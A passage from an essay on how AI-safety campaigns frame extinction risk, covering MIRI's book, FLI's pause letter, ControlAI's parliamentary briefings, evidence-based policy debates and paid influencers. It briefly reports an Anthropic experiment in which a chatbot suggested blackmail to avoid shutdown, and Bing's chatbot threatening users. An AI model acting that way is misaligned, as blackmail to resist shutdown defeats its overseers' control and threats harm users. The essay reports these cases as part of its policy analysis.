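MIRI's strategy fails this second test in one small place. MIRI wants policymakers to understand that AI will kill everyone, "including their children". Like the lines about children in the earlier table, this phrase makes the harm more vivid but adds no information, since "everyone" already includes children. A defender could say that people hear "everyone" without thinking of anyone in particular, and that the phrase corrects this.

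The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a harder case. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then found another detail deep in the research paper, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and got 10 million views. The new word had some basis in the research, but he chose it after the more representative one had failed to attract viewers. Whether the change was fair depends on whether viewers understood that this was an experiment and what the chatbot did in it, neither of which they could have learned from the title alone.

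Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, gives a blunter warning, but one that is easier to defend. He tells strangers in bars and airports that he is an AI researcher and thinks "we might all die". "Might" is accurate, he is reporting his own belief, and the strangers can ask him why he holds it.

It is less clear how much fear a small chance of extinction warrants. A 5% chance of losing eight billion lives could justify an enormous public effort, but it doesn't follow that anyone should feel terrified. As Valentine argued in 2022, terror helps mainly with dangers that people can escape within minutes. A campaigner can honestly urge a government to give AI higher priority without trying to make its ministers panic.

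### The 2023 letter and statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI explained that it believed the companies would like to pause but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. It also conceded that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI soon.

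More than 30,000 people signed, but that total is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it appears. FLI's staff wrote the letter with help from a few experts, including Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and most signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Some later hedged, and pranksters added false names after someone shared the letter too early. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories as part of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Wired* reported that relatively few of them feared a looming threat to humanity. A dramatic joint letter can therefore overstate people's fears, which is the opposite of MIRI's worry that a softened message understates them.

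No company paused, and a year later FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies had, if anything, sped up. He also listed government activity in the same period: an executive order by President Biden, a summit in Britain at which 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the European Union's AI Act. FLI had taken credit more readily in a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), writing that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

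The letter may have helped, but the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT had already put AI in the headlines. The letter's influence is easiest to trace at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. According to FLI, UNESCO used the letter to press member states to adopt its ethical guidelines for AI faster.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, took a different approach that May. Its 22-word statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability, date or policy. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details, and that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement,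 though none had signed the pause letter.

The heads of AI companies could sign the Center for AI Safety's statement because it committed them to nothing, and they went on building more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it could tell within six months that it had failed. The centre had asked only for agreement, so it succeeded at once, but nobody could later accuse a signatory of breaking a promise.

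In a poll of Americans soon afterwards, 59% supported the statement and 26% did not. When pollsters asked a new sample for their reasons, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, and 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics showed how serious the signatories were, but many of those who disagreed objected specifically to it.

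### MIRI's book

MIRI's 2024 strategy included a short book for the general public and a longer online reference for the complications the book would have to omit. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Its title expresses certainty about what would happen but gives no date. This spares them the embarrassment of a predicted date passing without the event, but it also gives readers no early opportunity to find out whether the claim is right.

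The book became a bestseller. PauseAI hoped it would "ignite public awareness" and organised a launch party in London with ControlAI. Its effect on opinion is hard to see in the polls. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages a month after publication, messages about extinction still came last, and no survey seems to have compared the book's readers with similar people who hadn't read it. The only measured result is that estimates rose after Soares's talk at Harvard, among people who had chosen to attend.

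MIRI decided not to make demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, partly because others were already doing so. It also thinks that nobody can safely demonstrate the abilities that worry it most, because "by the time they can, it will be too late". If that is right, people have to act on argument alone. But the sceptical researchers Gates interviewed wanted to see examples in existing systems, and Engagious's focus groups responded strongly to a real incident. MIRI therefore does without the kind of evidence that seems to persuade doubters best, though it supports other groups that provide it.

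### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI makes an alarming claim in a restrained manner. In late 2024 it began meeting British parliamentarians and asking them to support a four-sentence statement. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction as a priority, and ends by calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

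García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a young policy adviser has little authority to answer. Instead, she shows listeners the 2023 statement and its signatories, and watches them find names they know. When someone objects that the company heads are hyping their products, she points to scientists who don't profit from the warning and to employees who gave up shares to speak. This is testimonial evidence, which did worst in the AI Impacts poll. The poll's text gave a low figure for the risk, whereas ControlAI's statement gives no figure, and this difference may explain the poor result.

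By May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had publicly supported the statement. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues the account to February 2026, after 140 first briefings. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, and support grew faster. By February more than 100 had signed, and in July Fortune (2026) reported more than 125.

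She recommends building trust with parliamentarians, who meet confident people all day, by admitting when a question is outside one's expertise and saying how sure one is of each claim. After one of them interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began mentioning practical next steps earlier in the conversation, a change that research on perceived efficacy would support.

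García Martínez's results are good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't put off every politician. They are weaker evidence that it helped, because nobody gave a similar group of parliamentarians a milder statement, which more of them might have signed. The first sentence of ControlAI's statement also reports what other people have said, so a politician could sign it without personally expecting extinction. She also mentions other things that made politicians more receptive, including a scandal over AI-generated sexual images.

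Personal meetings seem to have won ControlAI most of its supporters in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that British members of the group's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which directly won 5 to 10 supporters. That is at most one supporter for every thousand emails, though the emails may have made other politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

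Some supporters have done more than sign. According to Hansard's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. The campaign has clearly changed what some politicians say, but it has not yet restricted what AI companies are allowed to do.

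### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of restraint. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

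The report summarises what researchers know, points out the gaps and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers include two people who would be unlikely to sign the same warning: Hinton, who warns of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks estimates of such risks are meaningless.

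This restraint has drawbacks. A government can praise the report and do nothing, because it makes no recommendations. The report also dates quickly. The 2026 edition says that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

But the report has also made alarm more respectable. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited it in a speech warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez quotes both the report and Kyle to parliamentarians. Bengio himself helped FLI with the pause letter and signed the one-sentence statement, so he has used a different tone for each purpose. A neutral report is much more useful for campaigners to quote than one written to campaign.

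### Demanding evidence as a way to delay

Opponents of a policy can use calls for evidence against it. In September 2024 California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence of the risks they address. Transformer reported a sudden increase in such calls at the time, often from people who doubted catastrophic risks and opposed the bill. The governor vetoed the bill, saying that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

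Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence prevents governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to serve as evidence. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

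Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what companies may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what may go into food. Process rules limit how they do it, often by requiring documentation, as nutrition labelling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule, because such a rule costs little and produces information. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

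They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation. They quote a former research chief at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's paper had not disclosed ties to AI businesses.

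The comparison is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that this call was insincere or wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves recommended more transparency, a possible register of powerful models and a system for detecting danger early. They had asked for a high standard only for highly committal policies, so it probably wouldn't apply to most of the 15 measures. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* mentions another difference from tobacco, which is that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the risks of their own products, though it adds that they might do so to persuade regulators to rely on them.

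The two sides then moved closer. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces a new version of the argument, which Bommasani and 19 others published in *Science* in July 2025. They warned that industries had used uncertainty to prevent action, cited Casper and colleagues, and asked governments to make companies disclose more about safety. The new version omits the demand for "a high evidentiary standard" and lists its authors' business ties. Both Bommasani and Casper helped to write the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree on, likewise asks policymakers to set up developer reporting that would generate evidence.

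The dispute matters for tone because larger requests need stronger claims. A campaigner who wants companies to report incidents can say, "We don't know how dangerous this is, and we should find out." MIRI can't use that argument for a worldwide shutdown, because a shutdown would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

A paper in *Science* suggests that people who disagree about the future could agree in advance on which evidence should trigger which response. MIRI would object that the decisive evidence may arrive too late. This disagreement is about whether AI will give clear warning signs before it becomes uncontrollable, and better communication won't settle it.

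### Paying influencers

In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups were paying or training online creators to spread their message. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society, including both job losses and catastrophe.

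ControlAI's viewing figures show the appeal of paying other creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, a popular science programme, got 1.8 million. The groups have published nothing comparable on whether viewers believed the message or acted on it.

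Sponsorship also complicates the argument from candour. The author and YouTuber Hank Green, whose channel made the *SciShow* episode, said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions and has also interviewed critics of AI hype. That is a reasonable policy for a science educator, but a warning from a trusted person is valuable partly because the person believes it, and viewers could easily assume that Green believed this one.

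David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser with his own political fundraising group, blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The phrase suggests that rich donors manufactured the fear. The Inquirer does report that wealthy people in technology spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants and non-profits that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

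The charge explains public opinion poorly. Most of that money went on persuading elites, and the public's main complaints are about jobs, electricity prices and children, not extinction. The industry also has more to spend on politics. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were preparing up to $200 million for the 2026 American elections, while FLI's programme for creators would cost $1.2 million a year.

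Paid messages can still damage trust, especially if viewers discover the payment later. Casper and colleagues criticised scholars for hiding their business ties because readers might judge the argument differently if they knew. The same standard applies to a creator paid by a campaign group. Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, says that money on both sides has also polarised the field, so that politicians now treat AI safety as something to embrace or oppose, and neglect AI's effects on civil rights.

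### One message or several

Campaigns adapt to their audiences. Janet Oganah, a creator in the Berkeley fellowship, talks mostly about work and jobs to followers who are largely women, many of them from the African diaspora. MIRI gives the public a short book and gives technical readers a longer reference, because it wants people who can find its mistakes to look for them. Both can do this without telling one audience something that another would find false.

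García Martínez expected Conservative and Labour politicians to need different approaches, but found that a politician's background, such as having studied computer science or worked on environmental problems, mattered more than party. Her rule is never to change the message to please someone, because people who are told different things compare notes and stop trusting the campaigner. A campaigner should therefore be willing for each audience to hear what the others heard. By this standard, a campaigner who really cares about jobs can choose to talk about them, but cannot tell the public that extinction is near while telling officials that it is a remote possibility.

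ControlAI's campaign comes close to being misleading. Its statement asks for regulation, but García Martínez says the conversation moved on to prohibiting superintelligence as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Starting with a smaller request is normal in politics, and the group has campaigned openly for a prohibition. Still, the statement's more than 100 supporters can't all be counted as supporting a ban, and a politician who saw the number presented that way would have reason to complain.

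García Martínez recommends speaking carefully in Parliament and not performing, but one of the YouTube videos that ControlAI made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title offers viewers something to do, which most warnings about extinction don't, but it promises far more than any 17-second action could achieve. It probably attracted people who would never read a briefing paper. A parliamentarian who had trusted ControlAI because it didn't exaggerate might trust it less after seeing the video's title.
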